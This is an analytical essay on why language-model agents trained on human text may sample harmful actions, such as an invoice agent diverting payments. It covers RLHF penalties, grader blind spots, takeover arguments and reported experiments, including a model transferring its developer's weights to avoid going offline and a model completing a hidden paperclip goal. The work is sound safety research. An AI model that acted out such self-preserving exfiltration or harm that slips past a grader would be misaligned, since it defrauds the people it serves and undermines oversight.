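# Harmful actions sampled from the tail of a language model trained on human text

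## Why a good model of human text might act harmfully

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly by people, and people write about fraud, sabotage and violence, sometimes because they have committed them. A model that predicts this writing well must give such acts some probability. If a company lets the model take actions, such as paying bills or running commands on a server, the model could occasionally take a harmful one from the tail, or improbable end, of its distribution. This could happen even if training went as planned and left the model with no wrong goal.

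### From predicted text to action

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a context, which includes instructions, conversation, tool results and its own earlier output, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate routine draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Training penalizes the model for giving low probability to the token that came next in the training text, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in that text. A model that achieved this would be a faithful generative model, which real models approximate.

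Operators can change the sampling probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the sampling routine raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two options have probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, the rarer one comes up about once in a million draws at temperature 0.5 and about three times in a hundred at temperature 2. At temperature zero the routine always takes the most probable token, which would seem to remove the tail. But in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a long analysis of how people might use pure predictors safely, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) found that davinci, a base model (one trained only to predict text), tended to repeat itself and recite memorised passages at temperature zero.

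The harmful behavior a base model learns from human writing can be ordinary. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's completion, David puts his own ambition first and writes her a lukewarm reference. People do this, so it is a likely continuation of the story.

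Developers first got an assistant from such a model by giving it text laid out as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, then sampling the assistant's lines. One early prompt contained fourteen conversations in which the assistant had been helpful. Developers now add post-training, which is further training on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning (which makes rewarded outputs more probable). Marks and colleagues hold that the result is still largely a predictive model, but one that now produces a particular persona, meaning a character whose behaviour the model generates in a given context. They are unsure how complete this account is.

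The step from assistant to agent is mostly plumbing. Software around the model looks for text in an agreed format, such as the name of a payment function followed by an amount and an account number, and executes it. Engineers call this a tool call. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) could still set apart systems whose only possible action is to emit text from agents to which a person delegates action in the world. Tool calls remove most of that difference, because the text now moves the money. A forum post, *language models are not inherently safe*, gets to a similar place from theory. One can train a reinforcement learner on the game of guessing the next token, and one can recast many tasks of action as token prediction, so the label "predictor" does not settle how dangerous a system is. (The post's own worry is about dangerous computations inside the model, a different matter from rare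 outputs.)

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model acted on a single sampled token. The researchers gave the model the goal of avoiding ten minutes offline. It could choose a harmless option or a harmful one, which was to transfer its developer's proprietary model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an unauthorised outsider. The token for the harmful option had an average probability of 0.84 across ten versions of the prompt. The model sampled that token in 24 of 30 runs, about as often as that probability predicts. In a second stage, the model could act on a fictional archive in a sandbox, and its action matched the sampled token in all 30 runs.

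### The argument in premises

Consider an agent that pays a company's invoices. Its context contains its instructions, an invoice and the supplier's bank details, and it has a tool for making payments. Suppose that the training text contains many human clerks in this position, and that one in 1,000 of them would divert the payment to their own account. This figure is invented for illustration.

1. People sometimes commit harmful acts, and they describe these acts in text that ends up in the training data.
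2. A faithful generative model gives each continuation the frequency it has in that text, harmful continuations included.
3. An agent acts by sampling from the model's probabilities.
4. So some of the agent's actions are harmful, about as often as harmful actions follow the same kind of context in the text.

Sampling one unlikely token can lead the invoice agent to produce further harmful tokens. When the model begins a payment call, the function name and the amount are close to certain, but an honest clerk would then enter the supplier's account number and a dishonest one would enter a private account number. If the two numbers start with different digits, the model assigns probability 0.999 to the supplier's digit and 0.001 to the other. If the model samples the rare digit, that digit joins the context, and the model is then likely to continue as a stealing clerk would, with the rest of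 the private account number and perhaps a reassuring entry in the ledger. Marks and colleagues describe the same mechanism in attacks on assistants, where a reply that opens by complying with a harmful request tends to go on complying.

In this example, the harm probability (the chance that one sampled output in a given context is harmful) is 0.001. Some papers call it "elicitation probability" or "query risk". The argument gives a value for it only if we know how often harmful actions occur in the text, which we don't for most situations.

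Objections to the argument can mostly be grouped by the premise they deny. One objection to premise 1, which concerns what people do and write down, is that text is a poor sample of conduct. Newspapers report embezzlement but not clerks who pay on time, and embezzlers seldom keep a log of their payment calls, so embezzlement could be more or less frequent in text than in offices. In a narrow enough context, it could be absent from text altogether.

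There are two objections to premise 2, the claim that the model reproduces frequencies. First, a finite model may badly overestimate or underestimate the probability of very rare events. How much probability a model must assign to harm in order to predict well is a mathematical question. Second, companies rarely deploy base models, and post-training is meant to move probabilities away from the frequencies in human text. If it reduced the probability of the diverted payment from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, premise 2 would be false of the agent that pays the invoices. This second objection is the strongest for present systems, and settling it requires measurement.

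Premise 3, that the agent acts by sampling, seems the hardest to dispute. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, also describes a trained model as a probability distribution over behaviours from which actions are sampled. But an engineer can lower the temperature or have software check the sampled call before it runs. Payment software that rejects any account missing from the supplier's record would stop this theft every time. One can also accept all three premises and doubt that the conclusion matters much. A single diverted payment is a small crime, and more serious crimes usually take many steps, each of which the agent would have to sample. How much protection this provides depends on how much one bad step raises the chance of the next.

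### Learning the wrong thing and learning the right thing from bad data

An agent built on a generative model can do harm because it generalises wrongly, or because it models its data correctly and the data contain dangerous behaviour. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. For reward-based training, they describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing but not in use. For imitation, they attribute the problem to the people imitated. Humans are agents and "not always benign and trustworthy", so a model of their text should be expected to learn malicious behaviour along with grammar and reasoning.

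The invoice agent can fail in either way. If every training invoice bearing a known supplier's name was genuine, the agent may have learned to pay anything with a known name on it. This would be a misgeneralised goal, a wrong aim that fitted the training data, and the agent would pay forged invoices competently and without exception. A faithful model of clerks has no such aim. It pays forged invoices as often as clerks do, and on an ordinary day it diverts one payment in 1,000. Repeating the run can help to distinguish the two failures, though not always. More varied training examples may correct a misgeneralised goal, but more text by the same population of clerks only makes a faithful model's estimate of the one-in-1,000 rate more exact.

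How often a model acts harmfully depends heavily on its training data. The 2022 post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* discusses agents that developers make by training a predictor on records of people performing a task, with the actions encoded as tokens, and then asking it for a record with a high score. In one example, the human operators never knock over a vase, because they know that nobody likes broken vases. The model is then unlikely to knock one over whatever its objective, since such actions are far outside its training data. This reasoning is sound if the records contain no harmful actions, as the example assumes. If they contained one toppled vase per 1,000 runs, the same reasoning would predict that the model topples one vase per 1,000 runs.

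The post touches on both wrong generalisation and faithful modelling of bad data, but does not distinguish between them. It concedes that a generative model might produce novel outputs when given novel inputs. A commenter added a more specific case of failed generalisation, in which an agent that strays close to the vase, where the human operators never went, may behave erratically. The post also considers feeding the agent's own runs back into its training data, and warns that vase-breaking, deception and reward gaming could eventually become normal in that data. The model would then act harmfully because it had modelled bad data correctly.

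*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post from about the same time, comes closer to stating the argument directly. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of outputs, whereas an ordinary optimiser picks the single best. A natural source for the trusted set is a model of human behaviour, prompted with a description of a good person who wants to do the task. According to the post, such an agent would be about as safe as a human, though "we might get unlucky and sample a person who isn't so good". The post also argues that asking for an extremely capable person, or drawing many samples and keeping the best, improves performance but makes bad outcomes more frequent. Such selection could make an agent's probability of causing harm higher than the frequency of harm in the text. One commenter thought the trade-off between filtering and safety fairly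 unimportant compared with the chance that the training distribution was itself unsafe.

By 2023 Hubinger and colleagues had developed the idea into a fuller theory with a different emphasis. They treat a prompt as a condition, so the model returns what would probably follow if that text really existed in the world. They accept that if each sample has an independent chance p of being bad, an operator can draw only about 1/p samples before expecting a bad one. However, the bad samples they fear are predictions of what a malign AI would write. They judge text written exclusively by humans, even by relatively rare and unlikely humans, "likely to be fairly safe".

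They look beyond humans because the imitated population no longer consists only of humans. After GPT-3.5 had written a short essay on the future of AI, they had it complete the byline, and it named "an AI writer". When the byline came before the essay, it named Sophia. In a stranger case, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a common motive of dangerous machines in writing about AI. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this. Premise 1 should therefore be broader. For an agent whose context identifies it as an AI, the relevant frequencies may be those of AI systems in reports and fiction, and the frequency of dishonest clerks may matter little.

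Hubinger and colleagues were considering threats to human survival when they judged such a model "fairly safe". An agent that embezzles like a dishonest clerk could meet that standard, but a finance director would still object to it. Bengio and colleagues are not reassured even about the largest risks. They argue that ordinary human moral flaws could present a serious danger in a system that has superhuman capabilities and runs as many copies in parallel. Whether "about as safe as a human" is safe enough seems to depend on what the agent can access and how many copies of it are running.

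### Rare outputs and rare contexts

So far the example has assumed one fixed context. A deployed agent meets many, and its overall rate of harm is the average of the harm probabilities in those contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs. Very different agents can have the same average. One invoice agent might have a harm probability of 0.001 in every context, while another always diverts the payment in one context out of 1,000 and never does in the rest. Over a large and representative set of invoices, each diverts one payment in 1,000.

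The agent with the uniform rate causes harm through the output tail, the improbable outputs a model can produce in one fixed context, while the other agent causes harm through the context tail, the rare contexts in which a harmful output is much more likely than usual. A tester who picks one ordinary invoice and draws 10,000 outputs will see about ten thefts from the uniform agent and almost certainly none from the other. Sampling at temperature 0.5 cuts the uniform agent's rate to about one in a million but has no effect on an agent that is certain to steal in the rare context. Where the harmful token has a probability of 0.84, as in the experiment with the model weights, sampling at temperature zero would select it every time.

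A context tail is consistent with good modelling. If the agent's context includes emails showing that nobody reconciles the accounts, and a string of complaints about unpaid overtime, then clerks in that position probably do steal more often, and a faithful model should reflect that. Five hundred honest payments in the same context should make theft less likely. Bengio and colleagues conclude that strong assurances are difficult to get because operators cannot anticipate every context of use, and therefore cannot anticipate every persona.

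Hubinger and colleagues also note that their figure of 1/p applies if the model itself is uncertain, so that each sample carries a separate chance of a bad output. But an operator may be unsure whether a context leads to bad outputs even when the model's distribution is nearly certain. In that case the samples are all good or all bad, and drawing more of them hardly changes the risk. An estimate of "one in 1,000" therefore means little until one knows whether the chance comes from the sampling or from the choice of context. With real agents, it presumably comes from both.

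### Harm on request and harm that nobody requested

The argument from human text concerns harmful acts that nobody requested, such as the diverted payment, where the agent was told to pay the supplier and committed a theft instead. Most measurements of rare harmful outputs concern harmful answers to harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to build a weapon, because researchers can write the requests down, sample many replies and count those that comply.

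Rates of compliance with harmful requests don't tell us how often a model will act harmfully without being asked. In human writing, an answer usually follows a question, so a harmful question makes a harmful answer much more likely. An ordinary invoice doesn't make embezzlement more likely in the same way, which suggests that unrequested harm should be rarer. Post-training complicates the comparison, because developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests, and such requests are recognisable. A fraudulent payment call differs from an honest one by only a few digits. Training that makes refusals nearly certain may leave the probability of those digits almost unchanged, or may lower it too by making the whole persona more honest.

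Scoring is also harder. A grader can recognise weapon instructions from the reply alone, but to recognise the theft it has to check account numbers against the supplier's record.

The experiment with the model weights is an intermediate case. No user requested the transfer, but the prompt listed it as one of two options, so the model didn't have to generate that option itself. An invoice agent gets no such list, and a harmful call is only one of the many things the model could write at that point. The 0.84 figure comes from a choice between two listed options, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent would make a harmful call.

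## How much probability training on human text forces onto harmful actions

According to the argument, a model that predicts human text well must give harmful acts some probability. Every standard language model does this, however well it predicts. The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by their sum. Exponentials are always positive, so every string of tokens gets some probability, including gibberish. Judging an agent requires knowing how large the probability of harmful acts is, and training constrains that much less than the argument implies.

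### What the training loss requires

For each token of training text, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave the token that came next. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. If q were zero for any token that occurred, the average would be infinite, so a model can't rule out anything in its training text. But giving a rare event far too little probability raises the average only slightly, because the penalty applies only when the event occurs and grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the probability is too low.

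Take the token at which the invoice agent begins either the supplier's account number or a private one. Suppose the thieving digit has a true probability of 0.001 and the model gives it 0.000001. Once in 1,000 decisions, the loss is higher than it should be by ln(1000), or about 6.9 nats. In the other 999 it is slightly lower, because the model gave the honest digit a little too much probability. The average extra loss is

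0.001 · ln(1000) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.006 nats per decision.

This average is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If decisions like this make up one in a million training tokens, correcting the error would lower the overall loss by six billionths of a nat. A model can therefore have a near-perfect average loss and still assign theft a probability that is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

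The constraint weakens quickly as acts get rarer. Let δ be the model's average extra loss in some context, p the true probability of an act, and r the factor by which the model underestimates it. If p is small and all of δ comes from this one error, then approximately

ln r + 1/r = 1 + δ/p.

When δ is 0.001 nats, the model can underestimate the probability of an act by a factor of about 1.6 if the true probability is 0.01, about 6 if it is 0.001, and about 60,000 if it is 0.0001. Good average prediction therefore guarantees a useful minimum probability for fairly common misconduct, but almost no minimum for rare crimes.

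Training on human text doesn't do much to limit the probability of harmful actions from above either. If no clerk ever commits some act in a given context and the model gives it probability q, the extra loss is −ln(1 − q), which is about q when q is small. An extra loss of 0.001 nats would therefore allow the model to commit that act about one time in 1,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that because training minimises an average, a model can remain prone to highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

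All this assumes that the training text shows the true frequencies, and a finite sample may not. If one in 1,000 clerks in the agent's position steals and the text contains only 200 such clerks, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them steals. If none does, the loss on those examples is lowest when the model gives theft zero probability. Any probability the model still gives to theft comes from generalisation, perhaps from other clerks or other crimes, and its size can't be predicted from the loss formula.

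### What models do with rare text

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to check whether a model gives rare sentences the right probability. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by making an artificial language. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to learn. They could compute the exact probability of any sentence it produced. They then trained new models on a million of these sentences and tested them on another 500,000.

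The new models underestimated the probability of the test sentences, and the error was larger for rarer ones. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because an imperfect model's log probabilities must be too low on average over sentences drawn from the true distribution. The missing probability went to nonsense rather than to common sentences. When LeBrun and colleagues damaged sentences by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens, up to 30 times each, the model overestimated the probability of the damaged versions.

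As the training data grew to 30 million sentences, the error fell and then levelled off. It was worse for artificial languages whose next token was easier to predict. This may matter for an agent, since payment calls are very predictable text. But these were small models learning single sentences from another model, and LeBrun and colleagues note that real language probably has more structure than their artificial one.

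In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) also found too much randomness in much larger models. They studied four families of mostly base models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, and compared each model's average loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average uncertainty about the next token as it writes. The two are equal in a well-calibrated model. In these models the entropy was much higher than the loss, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Larger size barely helped with encyclopedia articles and stories but helped more with computer code. At the rate that Cao and colleagues consider typical of prose, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

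They explain this with a simplified model of rare tokens, in which a token is safe if it appeared at least twice in training, but a token that appeared only once causes the model to make errors when it enters the context. With m training tokens, the chance of producing such a token is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where α describes how steeply frequency falls from the most common tokens to the rarest. For code, α is about 1.5, so a thousandfold increase in data reduces the chance tenfold. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps, because there are always more rare tokens. Cao and colleagues suggest that the same holds for ideas, so that larger models keep memorising things they saw once and may later reproduce them. If so, a single account of an unusual fraud could stay in the tail of a very large model.

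Neither study sorted its text by whether it described harm, so applying the results to an agent takes some guesswork. A competent theft is a rare but well-formed sequence, and LeBrun and colleagues found that models underestimate the probability of such sequences. A garbled payment to a nonexistent account is closer to their damaged sentences. On this evidence, I expect a base model to steal competently somewhat less often than its training text implies, and to blunder more often. Post-training changes these probabilities again, since Cao and colleagues found that it lowers entropy and left the largest models with too little.

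### Frequency in text and frequency in life

Even a perfect model of text would reproduce people's conduct only as far as the text records it. Suppose again that one clerk in 1,000 steals, and that a theft is 100 times as likely as an honest payment to be written about. About 9 percent of the clerks in the text would then be thieves. Text can also understate how often people steal. An undetected theft looks like an ordinary payment in a company's ledger, so a model trained on the ledger couldn't distinguish the two.

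But a model conditions on its context, which usually shows what kind of document it comes from, so it doesn't apply one average frequency everywhere. If an agent's context looks exactly like a payment log, the relevant figure is how often thefts follow in payment logs, and the number of embezzlers in crime novels shouldn't matter. Published crime statistics don't give that figure, because they count offences across a population rather than across the situations in which an agent acts.

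Ambiguous context can raise the probability of a harmful action. Suppose a model assigns a 99 percent probability to continuing a real payment log, where one payment in 1,000 is a theft, and a 1 percent probability to continuing a crime story, where half the payments are thefts. The probability that the next payment is a theft is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006, and the story accounts for more than four-fifths of it. If each payment in the story had an independent 50 percent chance of being a theft, ten honest payments in the context would reduce the story's probability about a thousandfold. But writers tend to put the theft later in a story, so a real model should update less.

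The written record is even more lopsided for an agent whose instructions describe it as an AI. Until recently there were few real AI clerks to write about, while machines that turn on their owners had been common in fiction for decades. How much these stories affect real models in ordinary office work has to be measured, because it can't be reliably inferred from how common rebellious robots are in fiction.

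### The case that imitators are safe from the worst outcomes

The same reasoning can make a model of human behaviour look reassuring, because people almost never do the worst things that AI researchers worry about. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept everyone's death if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and they expect an advanced imitator to imitate well.

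Most of their paper responds to arguments that something inside the imitator could take over its behaviour. One argument is that accurate prediction requires a goal-directed component that decides what to attend to, and that this component would seize the world's resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component has only ever observed effects inside the computation, so it has no reason to learn that its choices affect the outside world. Another argument is that a component with its own goals could behave well during training so that training doesn't change it. They reply that its only useful job during training is to approve the output of whatever part imitates humans. A component that approved everything would do this equally well, so training should gradually remove the scheming one. They admit that this reply depends on the network's design. Both arguments concern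 components with the wrong goals, but an imitator without such a component could still have harmful actions in the tail of its distribution.

The argument is weaker in the tail. An imitator that is hard to tell from a human on average can still give a small probability q to something no human would do, and this raises its training loss by only about q nats. If q is one in a million, training puts very little pressure on the model to remove it. I don't think this overturns the conclusion about extinction, because a takeover would presumably require many unlikely steps that also worked. But confidence in that conclusion then depends partly on how hard a takeover is, as well as on how good the imitation is.

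A learner designed differently could have a stronger guarantee. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every available action and uses the leftover probability to ask its human demonstrator what to do. It asks less often over time. The paper proves an upper limit on how likely an event is with the imitator acting, provided the event would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout. Ordinary language-model training leaves no probability for asking, because the probabilities of the tokens always sum to one.

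*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains why the difference matters when developers restrain an agent by penalising it for departing from an imitator. With an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages over the hypotheses that fit its data, the rule amounts to "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". The cautious imitator changes this to "Don't do anything I might never do", but it may approve nothing, and it may keep needing to consult a human.

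Cohen and Hutter also consider an imitator that starts to treat its actions as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story to its usual end, a takeover. They think this is unlikely unless someone sets it up deliberately, because the actions in its data came from ordinary people. But agents today often start from instructions that say they are AI systems, so part of that set-up is now routine. Cohen and Hutter's other reply is stronger. A novelist who writes that a machine took over the world can't write a working plan for doing it, so a faithful imitation of the novelist wouldn't contain one either.

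That reply doesn't cover ordinary crimes, which novelists understand well. A novelist who needs a clerk to divert a payment can describe each step, and the steps would work if the text were sent to a payment tool. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to extinction. The absence of human examples is good evidence for that claim, but human text contains plenty of examples of embezzlement.

### Speed, numbers and abilities beyond the human range

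A person acts at human speed and in one body, but an imitator might run much faster and in very many copies. Cohen and Hutter's short argument doesn't discuss whether this matters, but *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum thread from about 2019, does. The thread proposed a plan whose appeal was the speed and number of the imitators: record households of cooperative people as they work at a computer, train a system to imitate them, and run many fast copies to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

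One commenter replied that people are reasonably harmless when they have little power over others, but that groups who gain power often turn against everyone else. They worried that a crowd of fast imitators could become a clique hostile to actual humans. The proposer answered that whoever controls what the imitators see can easily reward and punish them and can watch them constantly. This would make the problem more like running a large organisation than restraining an alien mind. Another participant doubted that anyone had found a robust way to keep such a power structure safe, and worried about how it would affect the people in charge.

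The objection about power shows again why the frequency has to be conditional on context. An agent that controls a company's accounts should be compared with people who control such accounts, and an agent that controls a country would have dictators among the people it imitates. The behavior of households at a keyboard is little evidence about either case. A faithful model of web text has been trained on text about both, and might well imitate powerful people accurately.

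Fast copies would also meet situations that no human has faced. They could copy themselves, and in one commenter's example they could never get a hug. They might work out that they were software and panic. The proposer suggested that the system call in the real humans whenever seeing what they did next would probably teach it something. This would help with unfamiliar situations, but it would slow the system down to human speed during them. Having many copies also makes rare events more frequent, even if each copy is no worse than a person.

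A separate worry is that training might produce better-than-human planning. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" could be a simpler description of people's behaviour than "achieve it as a human would". A learner that preferred simple descriptions might settle on the optimal version, which could involve seizing control of everything useful. Cohen and Hutter respond that no human has ever planned like that, so the data rule it out. A model that behaved like a human in most contexts and like a perfect planner in a few would be an oddly complicated fit to the data.

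The proposer in the forum thread gave much the same answer. A commenter called it very good but said that a neural network might discover planning in general before it learned the limits and shortcuts of human planning, and be dangerous in the meantime. The proposer also cited a theorem that, with enough data, a suitable Bayesian predictor gets arbitrarily close to the true probabilities of all events, even distant ones. The theorem applies only if the predictor assigns the true explanation a nonzero probability from the start, and it doesn't establish how close a real network is when its developers stop training it.

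### Whether minds built from human imitation would be ruthless

A more recent exchange is about the character such minds would have. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) argues with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI). He expects ASI to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, with no concern for who lives or dies, unless someone makes a technical breakthrough. He says explicitly that he doesn't expect this of today's language models.

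Byrnes thinks an AI has two practical ways to accomplish impressive things. It can search for actions that achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism and considers ruthless by default. Or it can learn to predict what a skilled human would do and then do it. He believes language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, mainly in their initial training, and aren't ruthless by default because the humans they imitate aren't. He worries about "brain-like" systems, which would learn from reward and plan with a model of the world. He largely agrees with Cohen and Hutter about what imitation does.

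He is pessimistic about superintelligence because he doesn't think imitation can produce it. Either language models will stay close to what humans already know and some other design will overtake them, or someone will push them far beyond it by adding consequentialism. He illustrates this with millions of AIs sealed in a box for thousands of years. To develop whole new sciences, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only some kind of objective could provide one. As they learned more from that objective, human text would influence them less.

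Several commenters disagreed that the only options were imitation and ruthlessness. One pointed out that humans invent things, so a truly good imitator of humans would too. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of learning a subject, but can't imitate the learning itself well enough to create a new subject. Another commenter thought it more than 50 percent likely that a system would stay decent if its training for good character continued while it learned. Byrnes doubted that this could work if the system kept learning without limit or human input.

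This disagreement matters a great deal for systems that keep teaching themselves, and much less for an invoice agent whose weights stay fixed while it works. If Byrnes is right about language models, the agent gets its character from the people in its training text and isn't a disguised sociopath. Some of those people are sociopaths, though. One commenter put the share at about 10 percent, without giving a source, and others pointed to how cruel ordinary people have been when it suited them.

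Byrnes defended human nature with the example of an elderly mother who is snowed in with her dying daughter and knows that nobody will ever find out how she behaves. She can comfort her daughter, do the dishes, or torture her daughter out of curiosity. He predicted that more than 90 percent of mothers would offer comfort. Most of the remaining mothers, less than 10 percent of the total, would presumably do the dishes, but a model that faithfully reproduced human behavior would also have to give torture a probability equal to the share of mothers who would choose it.

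## What post-training does to that probability

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, developers train a separate reward model to predict which output people will prefer, and the language model learns to produce outputs that score well. Because a model can sometimes score well with nonsense, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence between the two models, and most implementations as of 2026 use it, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If training works perfectly, the reward and the penalty are enough to calculate how likely a harmful act should be.

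### The probability that remains

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model gives to a complete output x, π(x) the new model's probability, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximise

(average of r(x) over outputs drawn from π) − β · KL(π, π₀),

where β sets the price, in reward, of each nat of divergence. Now define a third distribution,

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z. Putting this in place of r(x) turns the objective into

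β ln Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is π*. Its probabilities are the starting model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r(x)/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

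Suppose the starting model diverts one invoice payment in 1,000, and a diversion earns 5 points less reward than an honest payment. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of theft by exp(−10), or about 0.000045. The probability falls to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one theft in 22 million payments. It can't reach zero, for the same reason token probabilities can't.

If the developers double β to 1, theft becomes about 150 times as likely, at one payment in 150,000. When the starting model already commits a harm, the penalty pulls the probability of that harm back up towards the rate in human text.

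Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or share it among several that tied. Theft would disappear if honest payments scored higher, but the model's writing would also lose most of its variety. They also describe a hard rule, which multiplies the probability of every banned output by zero and rescales the rest. This removes every output the rule flags, although a standard network can only approximate the result.

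The formula doesn't cover all post-training. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert notes that developers follow different practices when they train on tasks whose answers software can check. Much of an agent's coding skill may come from such training, so applying the formula to an agent requires knowing whether its developers used a KL penalty and how large it was.

### Harm that the grader misses

The calculation assumed that the grader, meaning the reward model or whatever else assigns the reward, recognises every theft. Suppose it misses 1 percent of them because the private account has a plausible supplier name, and rewards these like honest work. The starting model commits such disguised thefts with probability 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵. Training does not discourage them, so the agent's total theft rate is about 10⁻⁵, more than 200 times the earlier figure.

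Lowering β doesn't reduce the thefts the grader misses, because there is no difference in reward for it to magnify. These thefts set a floor on the theft rate and make up more than 99 percent of the thefts that remain. Testing the finished agent with the same grader would therefore put the theft rate at about one in 22 million, when it is really one in 100,000.

Random mistakes raise the theft rate much less. If the grader missed each theft a random 1 percent of the time, the average reward gap would shrink from 5 points to 4.95, and the theft rate would rise only to about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The floor comes from kinds of harm that the grader consistently misses.

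A grader can also prefer the disguised theft. For example, it might give one extra point for a tidy ledger entry, which dishonest clerks take care to write. With β = 0.5, this would multiply the probability of those thefts by e², or about 7. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how bad such errors can get. If very large errors in the reward are rare enough (light-tailed), loosening the KL penalty still leads to better outcomes. If they are more common (heavy-tailed), a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model it started from. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, but the paper warns that future sources of reward may not.

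### Harm that training never samples

Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of an act when the model does it during training and gets a low reward. Suppose developers train the invoice agent on 100,000 rollouts, which are complete runs of a task from first step to last. An act with a probability of one in 1,000 per rollout will turn up about 100 times. An act with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10 percent chance of turning up at all:

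1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.095.

In the other 90 percent of cases, no grader ever penalises it, however good the grader is.

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ also looks optimistic, because as training makes theft rarer, it produces fewer thefts to learn from. At a probability of 10⁻⁵, 100,000 rollouts contain about one theft. Reaching one in 22 million by direct penalties alone would take far more than 100,000 rollouts.

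A network doesn't learn about each act separately, though. Penalising a diverted payment changes weights that also affect how likely the model is to forge receipts or pad expenses, and may make these acts less likely even if they never came up in post-training. How far this effect spreads is the main uncertainty in judging a post-trained agent. The formula gives the best possible distribution when the reward for every output is known, so it doesn't describe how a network generalises from the few outputs it has tried.

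### Why a small KL divergence is weak protection

A model can have a small KL divergence from a well-behaved starting model and still behave badly, because making a rare event certain can add little divergence. If the new model makes an event of probability ε certain and keeps the relative probabilities of the outcomes within it, its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/ε) nats. For an event with a probability of one in a million, this is 13.8 nats, or an average of 0.014 nats per token in an output of 1,000 tokens.

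An agent can stay much closer than that and still become much more dangerous. Raising the probability of theft from one in a million to one in 1,000 requires a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats, by the same calculation as in the previous section. With β = 0.5, a reward advantage of about 3.5 points for theft would be enough to cause this increase.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* explains why the problem could get worse as agents become better at finding high rewards. The penalty keeps the agent close to a base model, and the base model's training keeps it close, on average, to the people it imitates, but neither keeps the agent close to those people. Suppose a trusted clerk never diverts a payment, but a base model trained on a limited number of her payments gives diversion a probability of one in a million. An agent identical to the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite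 divergence from the clerk.

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised base model that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on shorter programs. One explanation is that the trusted people will go on behaving as they have. Another is that they will do so until some event that has never happened before, and will then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data equally well, since the event hasn't occurred. The second needs a longer program, though perhaps only slightly longer. If it takes 20 extra bits, it gets about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the first's weight. An agent can wait for the event and then act as the second explanation predicts, which adds about 13.9 nats, once, to its divergence from the base model.

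More data from trustworthy people doesn't improve this limit. The event only has to be something new, and the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows extremely slowly. As a practical comparison, the paper cites self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that nobody has recorded, even with enormous datasets.

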